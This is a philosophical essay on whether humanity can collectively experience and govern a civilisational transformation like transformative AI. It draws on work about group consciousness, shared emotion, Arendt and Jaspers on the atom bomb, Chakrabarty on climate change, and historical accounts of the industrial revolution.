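# Can humanity experience and govern a transformative technological change collectively?

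## What does it mean to call a transformation collective?

A collective transformation is, loosely, a large change in how a whole group of people lives, up to and including all of humanity. People discussing artificial intelligence (AI) often say in passing that humanity is entering a transition, that society faces a choice, or that we will all have to adapt. These are separate claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false. A change can reach everyone alive without people living through it together, and it can result from billions of separate choices without humanity having chosen anything. To answer whether humanity can experience and govern such a change collectively, we first have to settle what "transformation" covers, and then what "collectively" adds.

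### Transformation

By 2018 consultancies, think tanks and the White House were describing AI as "transforming" finance, the world and American life. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) cites examples like these and objects that writers seldom make clear how much change they mean. Scholars' definitions were only slightly clearer. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what counts as radical. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, had set the threshold at a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". That is firmer, but readers still have to work out what counts as comparable.

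Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start with irreversibility. They call a change "practically irreversible" if, by the time it has happened, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would disrupt hospitals and trade badly enough to kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons also qualify because great powers cannot go back to calculating about war as they did before. A related idea is lock-in, the point at which a technology is so widespread that changing course becomes extremely difficult. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from a typewriter patent of 1878 and survives despite its poor reputation. Applied to a whole society, lock-in means a state of affairs that later people can no longer change.

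Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of irreversible change by breadth (how many aspects of life it affects) and extremity (how much it alters them). Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of it would be a general rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI would also change the course of long-run measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define every level by potential effects because no one can be certain in advance what a given system will do.

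From here on, a "civilisational transformation" means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution in how most people live and work, and in who governs them and how. "Transformative AI" means AI whose effects on society would amount to such a transformation. This definition is close to Karnofsky's and matches Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radical" level, not the level they call simply "transformative".

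Because a change of this kind is irreversible, people who want to decide on it together have to do so before it is complete. Its breadth is the range of aspects of life it affects, and a change can be broad in this sense without affecting most people. To convey the size of the industrial revolution, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world output and average war-making capacity over some four thousand years, but an average can rise sharply while many people's lives stay much the same. They place the industrial revolution in British society between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, and someone farming in the Andes in 1800 would hardly have experienced it. The definition of a civilisational transformation therefore has to include "most people" as a separate condition.

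Philosophers also speak of transformation in the life of a single person. L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both "epistemically" transformative, teaching a person something she could learn only by undergoing them, and "personally" transformative, changing her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, gives the example of durian, a pungent fruit. A friend's report that it smells like dead rats does not tell anyone what eating it is like, or whether they will enjoy it. Tasting durian does not change a person's values, though. Becoming a parent often does, because it teaches people something that no description had conveyed, and in doing so alters what they care about and how they understand themselves. Paul is mainly interested in how this makes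 it difficult to choose rationally whether to have a transformative experience.

Paul notes briefly that people do not choose all transformative experiences, and *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) makes that fact central. War, forced migration and serious illness transform people who never chose them, and Carel and Kidd argue that ordinary experiences can also accumulate over years until they have changed a person as deeply as any single event. Both points fit a civilisational transformation better than the example of choosing to have a child does. Nobody chose the industrial revolution, and it must have reached many people gradually. Still, a society can be transformed without anyone in it having a transformative experience in Paul's sense. If the change is spread over enough generations, each one may grow up finding its own conditions ordinary.

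### Each of them, or all of them together

Some claims about a group are distributive, meaning they are true of the group because they are true of each member. For example, "The guests left" is true if each guest left. Other claims are collective, meaning they are true of the group as a whole. "The guests surrounded the house" is collective because no single guest surrounded it.

Logicians have an exact version. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004), a predicate P is distributive if its meaning alone guarantees that P holds of some things exactly when it holds of each of them. In symbols,

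P(xx) ↔ ∀u (u ≺ xx → P(u)),

where "xx" stands for some things and "u ≺ xx" means that u is one of them. "Is on the table" passes this test and "form a circle" fails it. So does a predicate of number: as McKay (2006) observes, some people can be fifty in number without any one of them being fifty in number.

Many sentences allow both a distributive and a collective reading, and these cause most of the confusion. Kirk Ludwig (2007) uses the example "We sang the national anthem", which may mean that each of us sang it separately, perhaps on different days, or that we sang it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* sets out Ludwig's explanation of the difference, which depends on the order of two phrases. On the distributive reading, for each of us there is a singing of which that person is the agent, while on the collective reading, there is one singing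 of which each of us is an agent. The collective reading doesn't require the group to be an additional singer. Someone can therefore make collective claims about humanity without believing that humanity has a mind separate from those of its members.

A collective claim can also imply very little about the people it describes. The guests may have surrounded the house by accident, each having wandered out to look for a car. "The guests surrounded the house" is still true of the group and not of any one guest, even though they had not agreed to do anything together and did not know they were doing so. People who call the arrival of advanced AI a collective transition usually mean more than this, but they do not all mean the same thing.

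### What "collective transition" can mean

People who call a transformation collective sometimes mean only that it affects everyone. Read literally, this is a distributive claim, meaning that it is true of humanity if it is true of each person, even if those people have no connection to one another. For example, an epidemic could cross the inhabited world in an age without news. It would reach every community, but each would take the disease for its own misfortune or punishment. Nobody would be aware of going through it with people three hundred miles away, and nobody would have decided on it.

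A stronger meaning is that people experience the change as theirs together. A shared experience, in this sense, is one that several people have of the same thing, each aware that it belongs to them jointly. Gerda Walther, a phenomenologist writing in 1923, tried to state what that takes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) lists her conditions. Two people share an experience of something if both experience it, each empathises with the other's experience, each identifies with it, and each is aware that the other does so. Now imagine that a spacecraft lands on a moon of Jupiter and a billion people watch the live broadcast, on every continent, each of them conscious that the others are watching too. The next morning they go to work as usual. The landing has changed next to nothing in their lives, and they had no say in it. (Nobody can empathise with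 a billion strangers one at a time, so on Walther's conditions the case is doubtful. It counts only if a vaguer sense of "everyone is watching this with me" is enough.)

The remaining possibility is that people decide on the change together. Suppose every government ratifies a technical treaty on how to register mining claims on asteroids, at a time when nobody can mine one. The governments have made a joint decision, by a recognised procedure, on behalf of nearly everyone. Few people have heard of it and nobody's life is different. A decision by governments may not be a decision by the people they govern, and what a group needs before it can decide anything is a separate question. But if the treaty counts as a collective decision, such decisions can happen without any widely shared experience and with hardly any effect.

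Real transformations are collective in some ways and not in others. A war can affect a whole population, who feel it intensely as a shared ordeal, even though a handful of ministers decided on it.

Deciding together is the easiest of these to claim on too little evidence, because other things resemble it, such as many people separately making the same decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and may each know of the other's plan, without intending to visit it together. Similarly, if every person on Earth took up AI systems and knew that everyone else had too, that alone would not be a decision by humanity.

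Joint causation can also be mistaken for collective change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses severe environmental damage that people cause as a side effect of pursuing their own projects. No single polluter has enough impact to intend severe damage, and the polluters as a group seem too loosely connected to intend anything. Philosophers dispute whether the polluters act jointly, but either way they caused the damage together without deciding to.

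### Who has to do what

Much practical advice depends on these distinctions. "Each person must adapt" implies that the change itself is a given and that each person has a separate duty, which they can fulfil or fail at alone. "Humanity must choose" implies that the change is still open and that no one can fulfil the duty alone. A person can vote, campaign and boycott products, and humanity may still not make the choice.

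If humanity turns out to be unable to choose, the duty to choose may fall on nobody. The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that a society has "no responsibility but the responsibility of its members". If he was right, "humanity must choose" is incomplete until someone specifies which people must do which part.

For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts to comment on how people will cope with AI, and 386 answered. Most said that relying on individual "grit" and on personal adaptation after the fact would not be enough, and they urged an "institutions-first" approach. The general conclusion is that "humans" need to build a highly coordinated system of support, but the recommendations are addressed to particular groups, and none to humanity as a whole. Governments should make treaties, draw legal red lines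 and require independent safety audits before deployment, and AI developers should submit to those audits. Business leaders, educators and local communities each have their own recommendations. Individuals should stop and reflect before deferring to a system and spend more time away from screens.

Slightly less than a tenth of the people invited took part, and they were self-selected, so their answers can't show what experts in general think. Anderson and Rainie call the exercise non-scientific. The answers also don't show that the institutions would succeed. But once the duties become specific enough to carry out, their subject changes from "humans" to organisations and persons.

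Confusing "each" with "all" also leads to errors of reasoning. If ten thousand workers lose their jobs and there are five hundred nursing posts, any one of them may be able to retrain as a nurse, but not all of them can. Conversely, a society may adapt, with output and employment back where they were, while many of its members never do. And when people say "we chose this" of a technology that a few firms built and billions of users adopted one by one, they spread the responsibility for building it over many people who had no part in that decision.

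## Can a group have an experience, or only its members?

"The nation mourned" can mean that each citizen mourned or that the citizens mourned together. Some philosophers take seriously a third reading, in which the nation itself had an experience of mourning, in addition to those of its citizens. If groups can have experiences in this sense, humanity might undergo a transformation much as a person does. Otherwise, a collective experience has to consist in some relation between the experiences of individual people.

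### Could a country be conscious?

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) defends the literal reading. He claims only that if materialism is true, the United States probably has a stream of experience over and above those of its citizens. "Conscious" here means that there is something it is like to be the thing, as there presumably is for a rabbit and isn't for a bowl of chicken soup. Materialism is the view that people are conscious because of how matter is arranged in them, with no soul or other immaterial ingredient.

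His first premise is that rabbits are conscious, which most materialists accept because rabbits' bodies and brains are so similar to ours. His second is that aliens who behaved as we do would be conscious too, whatever their physiology. If they learned English, joined our companies and wrote philosophy about their dreams, it would be a prejudice in favour of life on Earth to deny that they were conscious just because they had no neurons.

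Schwitzgebel imagines "Sirian supersquids", which think with a thousand detachable tentacles that stay in contact by light signals as they roam the sea. A supersquid is one thinker even though there are gaps between its parts. He also imagines "Antarean antheads", which look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Antheads appreciate Shakespeare, though none of the insects inside them knows of him. If antheads are conscious, a conscious being can consist of many separate animals, and if rabbits are conscious too, such a being need not be clever.

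The last premise is that the United States is a group entity of the right kind. It pursues goals, responds to threats, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and announces its positions to other countries. Its people also exchange a great deal of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If 1/300 of the stimulation of those cells counts as information passing between people, the total is also 10¹⁴.

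That calculation is generous. Schwitzgebel counts so much of what people see because they spend most of their time in surroundings that people have made, so an office worker staring at a wall may count as receiving information from whoever painted it. He concedes that the quantity of information would not be enough for consciousness anyway, since an enormous download between two computers presumably isn't conscious. His case rests much more on the country's coordinated, goal-directed behaviour, and on that point the comparison with a rabbit is harder to dismiss.

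One way to resist Schwitzgebel is to deny that a conscious whole can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated in 1965 that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can separately feel pain, in order to exclude swarms of bees. Schwitzgebel answers with a case from Ned Block. Suppose that tiny conscious organisms entered your brain and each chose to do the work of one neuron. Putnam's rule implies that you would stop being conscious, even though you would behave exactly as before and still insist that you were conscious. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offered materialists another principle for excluding the United States. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may not exclude the groups that actually exist, that it makes a group's consciousness depend strangely on structural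 details inside its members, and that it looks ad hoc.

Even if the argument works for the United States, it may not work for humanity. Daniel Dennett objected that the country's behaviour is impoverished compared with a person's. Schwitzgebel answers that the country probably does more things than any individual does, but adds that this may not be true of humanity as a whole. Unlike the United States, humanity has no government or foreign ministry and, as far as anyone knows, no other society to negotiate with.

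### List's objection from integration

Christian List accepts that suitably organised groups such as firms, courts and states can be agents, with their own beliefs and goals that they act on. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015) he grants that they can even be aware of things. On his account, the FBI is aware of a fact if it holds an explicit belief about it that it can retrieve and report. He says his university "sleeps" during vacations, when its email servers send automatic replies, and wakes only for an emergency. But awareness in this sense depends on what a system can do with information, and a system could conceivably do all of this and feel nothing. Whether groups have experiences therefore depends on which features of a system bring experience with them.

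List's candidate is the integration of information. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed, a system is more conscious the higher its value of Φ ("phi"), a measure of how far its parts depend on one another. List uses a simplified version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Take a system of on/off switches and divide it into two parts, A and B. Hold the present state of A fixed, set B at random, and see how uncertain the next state of A becomes. In symbols,

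EI(B→A) = H(Y_A | X_A),

where X_A is A's present state, Y_A is its next state, and H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits (here averaged over A's possible present states). Do the same in the other direction and add the two results. Then find the division that makes this sum smallest in proportion to the size of the smaller part. That is where the system comes apart most easily, and Φ is the sum for that division.

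If two switches each reverse their own state at every step, randomising one leaves the other perfectly predictable, so Φ is 0. If each copies the other instead, randomising one makes the other's next state equally likely to be on or off. That is one bit of uncertainty in each direction, so Φ is 2.

Some evidence suggests that integration matters for consciousness in brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to produce consciousness, which defenders of integrated information theory attribute to the cortex's greater integration. When researchers stimulate a conscious person's cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and complex. As consciousness fades, the response becomes either local or uniform. The theory remains controversial, as List says, and Aaronson has described a number-crunching system that would have a high Φ without being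 plausibly conscious. List can accept that example because his argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for a high level of consciousness.

He thinks real groups fall well short of it. Corporations and states divide into units that depend much more on their own internal workings than on each other. A board of directors would stay fairly orderly if a random process replaced some of its members, because the rest would respond sensibly and follow procedure. Most of a group's information processing goes on inside individual heads rather than between them. List concludes that a group's Φ would be far lower than a mouse's. Tononi's theory also includes an "exclusion postulate", under which only the most integrated level in a set of nested systems is conscious. A person's brain is presumably more integrated than any organisation the person belongs to, so the postulate would rule out consciousness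 in the organisation.

List estimates that Φ is low in actual groups from their general features, without calculating it for any company or state, so a defender of group consciousness can dispute the estimate. *What it might be like to be a group agent* accepts integration as a possible test and argues that groups could in principle pass it, though their experience would probably be very different from ours. List also allows for a science-fiction group with a high Φ. Alternatively, a defender can reject parts of the theory. Schwitzgebel points out that, given the exclusion postulate, a large enough election with enough ballot measures could make every voter lose consciousness, and that one more mail-in ballot could be enough to trigger this. The voters would notice nothing and behave as before. That seems a good reason to doubt the postulate, but it doesn't affect List's estimate.

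The estimate is lower still for humanity. In 1400, the species could have been divided into the people of the Americas and those of Europe, Asia and Africa, with negligible dependence between the two groups. Trade and telecommunications have since connected them, but humanity is still easier to divide into countries than most countries are to divide into smaller parts.

If humanity had its own stream of experience, that would also be of little use to individual people. Schwitzgebel advises defenders of his view not to claim to know what, if anything, the United States feels when it enforces an embargo. Americans could spend their whole lives as parts of a conscious country without noticing. When people say they lived through a war together, they mean something they themselves were conscious of.

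### Feeling something together

On a weaker view, only individuals have experiences, but they can share them. The German philosopher Max Scheler gave the best-known example early in the twentieth century. A father and mother stand beside the body of their child. Scheler held that they feel the same sorrow together, and that it is a mistake to describe it as the father's sorrow plus the mother's sorrow plus each parent's knowledge of the other's. A friend who comes in and feels sorry for them is responding to their grief, while the parents are both responding to the child's death.

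Sharing an emotion is easily confused with emotional contagion. In *Você, eu e nós*, a Portuguese translation of his paper on sharing emotions, Zahavi (2014) borrows Scheler's example of someone who walks into a bar and catches its cheerful mood. The newcomer may not be aware of the other drinkers as individuals, and the cheerfulness is simply his own. Sharing a feeling also differs from understanding it, since you can see a colleague's joy at a promotion while being disappointed by the news yourself.

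In 1922, Edith Stein considered a larger group, a troop of soldiers that has lost its leader. A soldier might grieve as deeply for a private friend, but he feels this grief as a member of the troop and takes it to be the troop's. His comrades may feel the loss more or less strongly than he does. Stein held that the troop's grief exists only in what the soldiers feel, so she didn't conclude that the troop had a consciousness of its own. Her example comes closer than Scheler's to the case of a nation or a species, because the mourners can differ in how they feel and need not all be intimate with one another. On her account, even a recruit who had barely met the leader could share in the grief.

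Scheler's and Stein's examples are hard to reconcile with the view that only individuals can have feelings. Hans Bernhard Schmid responds in *Shared Feelings* (2009) by taking Scheler's "same sorrow" literally. On this reading, the parents have one grief with two subjects, rather than two griefs that match. Their grief is like the border between France and Spain, which is a single border even though it looks different from each side.

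A feeling is harder to share than a border, however. If the mother's grief eases after a year and the father's does not, it is unclear what has happened to the single feeling. (Schmid could say that they have stopped sharing it by then.) Chelstrom, in *Pluralities Without Reified Wholes*, objects that the conscious subject of a thought is distinct from the subject the thought refers to. When the mother thinks "we are grieving", her thought is about both parents, but only she is thinking it.

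On Zahavi's account, people who share an emotion each have their own feeling, but each feeling depends on the other. His example is a couple watching a film. Each enjoys the film and is aware that the other is enjoying it, and this awareness changes what the enjoyment is like. León, Szanto and Zahavi (2017), in *Emotional sharing and the extended mind*, call this "constitutive integration". The dependence is constitutive, not merely causal, because each person's enjoyment would have been a different experience without the other's. By contrast, a neighbour's laughter through the wall might put you in a good mood, but a glass of wine could have produced the same mood.

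Dependence isn't quite enough for a shared experience. Zahavi considers a sadistic attacker who takes pleasure in his victim's terror, and whose pleasure terrifies her further. They are aware of each other and their emotions depend on one another, but nobody would say that they share an experience, because they have no sense of being in it together. Gerda Walther called this missing sense a feeling of togetherness.

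Zahavi's account seems the better of the two. It explains why the parents' grief differs from two private griefs without requiring a feeling they own jointly, and it still holds if one of them recovers first. But it fits a couple much more easily than a population. Schmid's later work is more helpful for large groups. In *Communal feelings and implicit self-knowledge* (2016), he argues that people can be aware of themselves as members of a community without ever thinking about themselves as "we". If he is right, people can share an experience without all of them reflecting on their membership.

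### People who never meet

In these examples, people are experiencing the same thing, are aware of each other, and have a sense that the experience is "ours". It is less clear whether these conditions hold when people know of one another only through newspapers, broadcasts and screens.

The common object is the easiest of these to have at a distance. León and Zahavi (2016), in *Phenomenology of experiential sharing*, discuss a case from Alfred Schutz, an Austrian phenomenologist, in which two people watch a bird in flight and one notices the other's head turning as his own does. He can then say that "we" watched it. Two people trading insults face to face may be far more absorbed in each other, but León and Zahavi hesitate to call this a shared experience, partly because the two have no joint focus on anything else. A broadcast can supply that focus. In the earlier example, a billion viewers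 see the same spacecraft land on a moon of Jupiter.

A slow social change is much harder to experience together than a bird or a landing. One person may experience it as losing a job and another as getting cheaper medicine, and neither may realise that these have a common cause. A historian could describe them as living through one change, but they have no common object of experience until someone names the change and they recognise it in their own lives.

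Mutual awareness is more demanding. Nobody could meet Walther's conditions with each of billions of strangers. Even between two people, the conditions could lead to an infinite regress, since each person might need to be aware of the other's awareness of their own awareness, and so on. León and Zahavi suggest that the regress can stop early because awareness of the other can stay in the background. The couple in the cinema are watching the film, and paying too much attention to each other would spoil the experience.

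Background awareness can extend to a large group because a viewer can know that other people are watching without thinking of anyone in particular. But Schutz distinguished the people we meet face to face from those he called contemporaries, who are alive at the same time but out of reach. People who meet face to face affect each other immediately, as each responds to being seen by the other. Someone watching a broadcast alone may respond to the rest of the audience, but they can't respond to her because they don't know she exists.

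Walther thought that a community could include people who have never met. What she called "objectual communities" are held together by attachment to something such as a religion, a territory, a work of art or a scientific method, and their members can feel united with people they will never meet. But she thought that merely supposing there are others like oneself, without knowing anything about them, does not make a real community. Members must have reciprocal relations, though in objectual communities these can be indirect.

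A one-way broadcast gives viewers little of this. Two-way media provide more, because one person's words or actions can reach strangers and change how they respond, perhaps through several intermediaries. But most participants see only a small selection of the others. Suppose a viewer believes the world is in mourning because every clip she sees shows people weeping, when in most places people are indifferent. Her grief depends on her impression of the others and hardly at all on what they feel. On Zahavi's account, she seems to be mistaken in thinking that she shares it with them.

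People who are far apart can still feel that an experience is "ours", but that feeling alone is not reliable evidence that they share it. Someone watching a recording that they believe is live might feel united with millions of fellow viewers when nobody else is watching. Zahavi reports that John Searle accepts that a person could have a "we" intention even as a brain in a vat, if nobody else existed. That may be right about what one person can think or feel, but sharing anything requires at least two people.

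People can also know of one another and cooperate without a sense that what they are doing is "ours". Walther gives the example of three scientists in three countries who work on the same problem, each knowing of the other two, and denies that this makes them a community. In another of her examples, labourers work together to finish a building but regard each other with suspicion or indifference. They have a common goal and affect one another all day, but lack the feeling of togetherness. People who all know that a change is affecting everyone could easily be in the labourers' position, particularly if some of them expect to gain what others will lose.

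### At the scale of billions

Billions of people can't share an experience in the way the grieving parents or the couple at the cinema do, because both cases depend on particular individuals responding to one another. They might share something like the mourning of Stein's troop, in a thinner form. They could attend to the same event or recognise the same change, know in a general way that others were doing so, and feel it as members of the same group. If their responses also reached one another, even indirectly, they would meet Walther's limit. On Walther's account, they wouldn't have to feel united all the time, because lasting, habitual bonds matter more to communal life than moments of felt unity, which dissolve quickly.

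To feel a change as members of humanity, people would need to care about belonging to it, and most seldom have occasion to think about that. A soldier knows which troop he is in because there are other troops, but there is no comparable group outside humanity. Whether people have ever felt a change this way is a historical question.

It would also be an experience of billions of people, but not of everyone. Infants could not take part, and neither could anyone who had never heard of the change or had no interest in what it meant for others. A farmer who loses her land because of decisions made by machines on another continent, but blames a bad year, has had her life transformed without sharing in the experience.

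## Have people ever lived through a change as one humanity?

In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote that "the unity of the earth has come". Mahrdt (2018) explains in *On the Indispensability of Complete Openness for the Future of Humanitas* that he meant transport and communications had made the earth one world. To share an experience on that scale, billions of people would have to attend to the same change, know that others were doing so, and feel it as members of one group. If Jaspers was right about the date, hardly anyone before the twentieth century could have known that people across the world were attending to the same change.

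Jaspers had been thinking about this since at least 1931, when he wrote about what he called "epochal consciousness". *The Human Condition in the Anthropocene* (Chakrabarty, 2015) describes it as a modern state of mind, possible only once people believed they could remake the conditions they lived under and felt responsible for the result. On this account, the French Revolution was perhaps the first event to prompt it, because the revolutionaries set out to rebuild life on rational principles. Even after the Terror, people remained uneasy about a social order they now knew they could alter.

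The atom bomb gave Jaspers a more urgent case. In 1958 he wrote that either all of humanity would perish or its moral and political condition would change. He addressed his book to the general reader who listens to the physicist, the soldier and the theologian in turn and has to form an overall judgement. He said this reader was "every individual", but complained that most people would rather not discuss the bomb, and compared them to a sick man who forgets his cancer. Chakrabarty points out that this complaint conflicts with the claim that the reader is every individual. If a person reaches epochal consciousness by following a line of thought, most people can live through an epoch without reaching it.

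### Arendt on common danger

Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, was a former student of Jaspers. Her essay "Karl Jaspers: Citizen of the World?" accepts his facts but is much less hopeful about them. She wrote that, for the first time, all peoples had a common present. An important event in one country could no longer be marginal to the history of another, and people felt the shock of events on the far side of the globe. But they had no common past, and nothing guaranteed them a common future, since the technology that had joined them could also kill them all.

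Arendt found no stronger symbol of human unity than the possibility that a few people in one country could end all human life with atomic weapons. She called the resulting solidarity "negative" because it rested on fear of global destruction.

Arendt thought that shared fear of weapons was not enough to unite humanity. People who fear each other's weapons have an interest in banning them, but they may also wish the world were less unified, so the fear can drive them apart. Positive solidarity would require political responsibility. In her view, citizens are responsible for what their government does in their name, even if they did nothing wrong themselves, but responsibility for everything done anywhere on earth would be unbearable. She expected people to react to that burden with apathy, isolationist nationalism or blind rebellion. She also worried that a common present without a common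 past would make everyone's own traditions seem irrelevant, leaving a unity with very little in it.

She did not think a world state would solve this. She thought that a single power with a monopoly of force over the whole earth would be a tyranny and would end politics, which depends on many peoples limiting one another. In the passages Mahrdt quotes, the new unity is a fragile product of "technical mastery over the earth", and only a framework of universal mutual agreements could guarantee it.

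Cold War fear was probably even less shared than Arendt's phrase suggests. An American who feared Soviet missiles and a Russian who feared American ones were in the same danger, and each could know that the other was frightened, but each feared the other's country. Some people did come to see the bomb itself as the enemy, and perhaps they shared a fear with people on the other side, but they first had to set aside the more obvious view that the other country was the enemy.

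She considered shame as well as fear. *Arendt's Solidarity* reproduces an earlier passage in which she responds to Germans who said they were ashamed of being German by saying that she was ashamed of being human. She thought that people of many nationalities felt this shame and that it was what remained of international solidarity, though it had not yet found "an adequate political expression". Shame fits the requirement that people feel something as members of humanity better than fear does, because a person can fear the bomb purely on her own account but has to see herself as part of humanity to be ashamed of being human.

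### Can anyone experience being a species?

Chakrabarty denied that people can experience themselves as a species. His 2009 essay *The Climate of History* responds to the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had hoped that people would save themselves by coming to understand themselves "as a unified species". Chakrabarty asks who this "we" would be. Historians in his tradition explain the past by reconstructing what it was like for the people in it, as E. P. Thompson did for English workers under early capitalism. Nobody can do that for *Homo sapiens*, because people can infer that the species exists and that its members have together altered the climate, but "one never experiences being a concept".

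This argument proves less than it seems to. A nation is also too big for anyone to perceive, yet people mourn as members of one. Chakrabarty allows that someone might identify emotionally with the word "mankind", but he argues that she still wouldn't know what being a species is, because in the history of life humans are one instance of a general category, just as beetles are. That seems right, but the parents and soldiers who share a grief need to feel the loss as theirs, not to know what it is like to be a family or a troop. So people could perhaps go through a change as fellow human beings even if Chakrabarty is correct about the species.

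Chakrabarty's other observation, that people experience "specific effects of the crisis but not the whole phenomenon", is harder to answer. A farmer experiences a drought and a householder a flood, and people can tell only from measurements and models that both are part of the same change. A nuclear war would have been different, he notes, because somebody would have had to decide to start it. Climate change is a side effect of what people were doing for other reasons.

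He concludes that climate change does raise the question of a human "us", but that this "us" comes from a sense of shared catastrophe and nobody can experience it directly. He calls this a "negative universal history" and says it requires a global approach to politics "without the myth of a global identity". The idea is close to Arendt's negative solidarity, although he reaches it through the philosopher Theodor Adorno.

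### Who is "humanity"?

In *The geology of mankind?* (2014), the human ecologists Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg object to the word "humanity" in accounts of climate change, arguing that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. They criticise scientists and historians who trace the burning of fossil fuels to abilities that humans acquired through evolution, such as handling fire. They also think that this explanation discourages action. If climate change follows from human nature, people can do little about it, but they can hope to change an economy that particular groups built for their own benefit.

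Malm and Hornborg also rejected Chakrabarty's 2009 claim that climate change, unlike an economic crisis, offers "no lifeboats" to the rich. Chakrabarty had pointed to recent fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California. Jessica Barnes later made the same objection about the fires, which are probably less devastating for households that have insurance and a car to leave in.

Chakrabarty anticipated part of this in the original essay, where he asks why the world's poor, who emit so little, should be included in the "mankind" that caused the problem. He accepts that people stumbled into a fossil-fuel economy through historical accidents, and that nothing inherent in the species made it happen. But he thinks a history of capitalism can't explain why a warmer planet is a crisis for humans. That explanation requires knowing which temperatures human life depends on, and those limits are the same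 under socialism and capitalism.

In *Climate and Capital* (2014), Chakrabarty adds a thought experiment. Suppose the world had the same number of people and the same fossil fuels, but everyone were equally prosperous. That world would be fairer, but its climate would be worse, because billions of people who now burn very little would be burning a lot. Chakrabarty infers that the crisis is not logically a result of inequality, since the effect on the climate depends on the quantity of greenhouse gas. In the same essay, though, he says that about a fifth of humanity is responsible for most emissions so far. The thought experiment shows that a more equal humanity could have caused the problem, while Malm and Hornborg were talking about the people who did cause it. The two sides hardly disagree about who those people were.

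He answered the point about lifeboats in *Whose Anthropocene?* (2016). Climate change affects rich and poor differently, he says, but it affects all of them. The poor suffer more for now, but in the long run the rich and their grandchildren would have to live on the same damaged planet, without the cheap labour that their wealth has depended on. He finds it odd that critics on the left share some rich people's belief that the rich can always buy their way out. If they could, he asks, why would rich countries ever do anything about climate change?

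This is a good reason for rich people to act, but it doesn't show that they are living through the same thing as anybody else. "It affects everyone" is a distributive claim, true of each person separately. Someone who gives up her farm because the wells are dry and someone who pays more to insure a beach house are both affected by climate change, but each would recognise little in the other's experience. Malm and Hornborg's objection also matters for whether people feel united, because those who believe that others caused their losses and are protected from the consequences have an obvious reason to refuse to call climate change "ours".

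### The industrial revolution as people lived it

A civilisational transformation is by definition comparable to the industrial revolution, so the closest precedent is the experience of people who lived through that revolution. Britain industrialised first. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compares British output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for prices) to try to establish who gained and when.

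| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |

The "pause" is the first of these periods. Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen attributes the pause to new machinery, which raised the demand for capital. The rate of profit roughly doubled between 1800 and 1840, and capital owners reinvested their profits in more machinery, which eventually made workers productive enough to be worth higher wages.

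Sixty years is longer than most people's working lives at the time. Someone who started work in 1785 and died in 1840 lived through one of the largest changes in human history, and on these figures her wages would have risen by something like a fifth of a per cent a year. A mill owner of the same age could have become rich. Their grandchildren, working in the 1880s, would have had good reason to describe industrialisation as a general improvement. (Economic historians dispute the wage figures, and Gregory Clark's series shows larger and earlier gains.)

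Average wages don't measure how people saw their own lives. For *Liberty's Dawn* (2013), the historian Emma Griffin read more than 350 autobiographies by working people and reached a more cheerful view than Engels. Many of the men described steadier work than their fathers had known. If they disliked a master, they could leave and find another, and the growing towns had night schools, chapels and political clubs where some of them learned to speak in public and organise. They tended to feel they had gained freedom. Women gained much less freedom, since they were still responsible for the home and had few well-paid jobs open to them. For many children, industrialisation meant starting work younger and working harder.

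Griffin and Allen disagree less than they seem to. A labourer whose daily wage stays the same but who finds work on more days of the year is better off, and a wage index can miss that gain. But Griffin's autobiographies come from people who had learned to write and had lived long enough to look back, and few of them were women. The sample probably leaves out the people who fared worst.

How people experienced the industrial revolution depended greatly on who they were, even among working people in one country. A father in steady work had a quite different experience from his eight-year-old child in the mill.

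Most of them also had no name for it. Engels and some French writers were using the phrase "industrial revolution" by the 1840s, but it became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, decades after the change he described had ended. People at the time did argue about parts of it, including machinery, the factory system and the price of bread, and some of them acted together. The Luddites broke textile machines in the 1810s, and Thompson argued that by the early 1830s English workers had come to feel that they had interests in common. The industrial revolution did produce shared experience on a large scale, but on Thompson's account these workers shared membership of a class, and they became aware of it largely through conflict with their employers.

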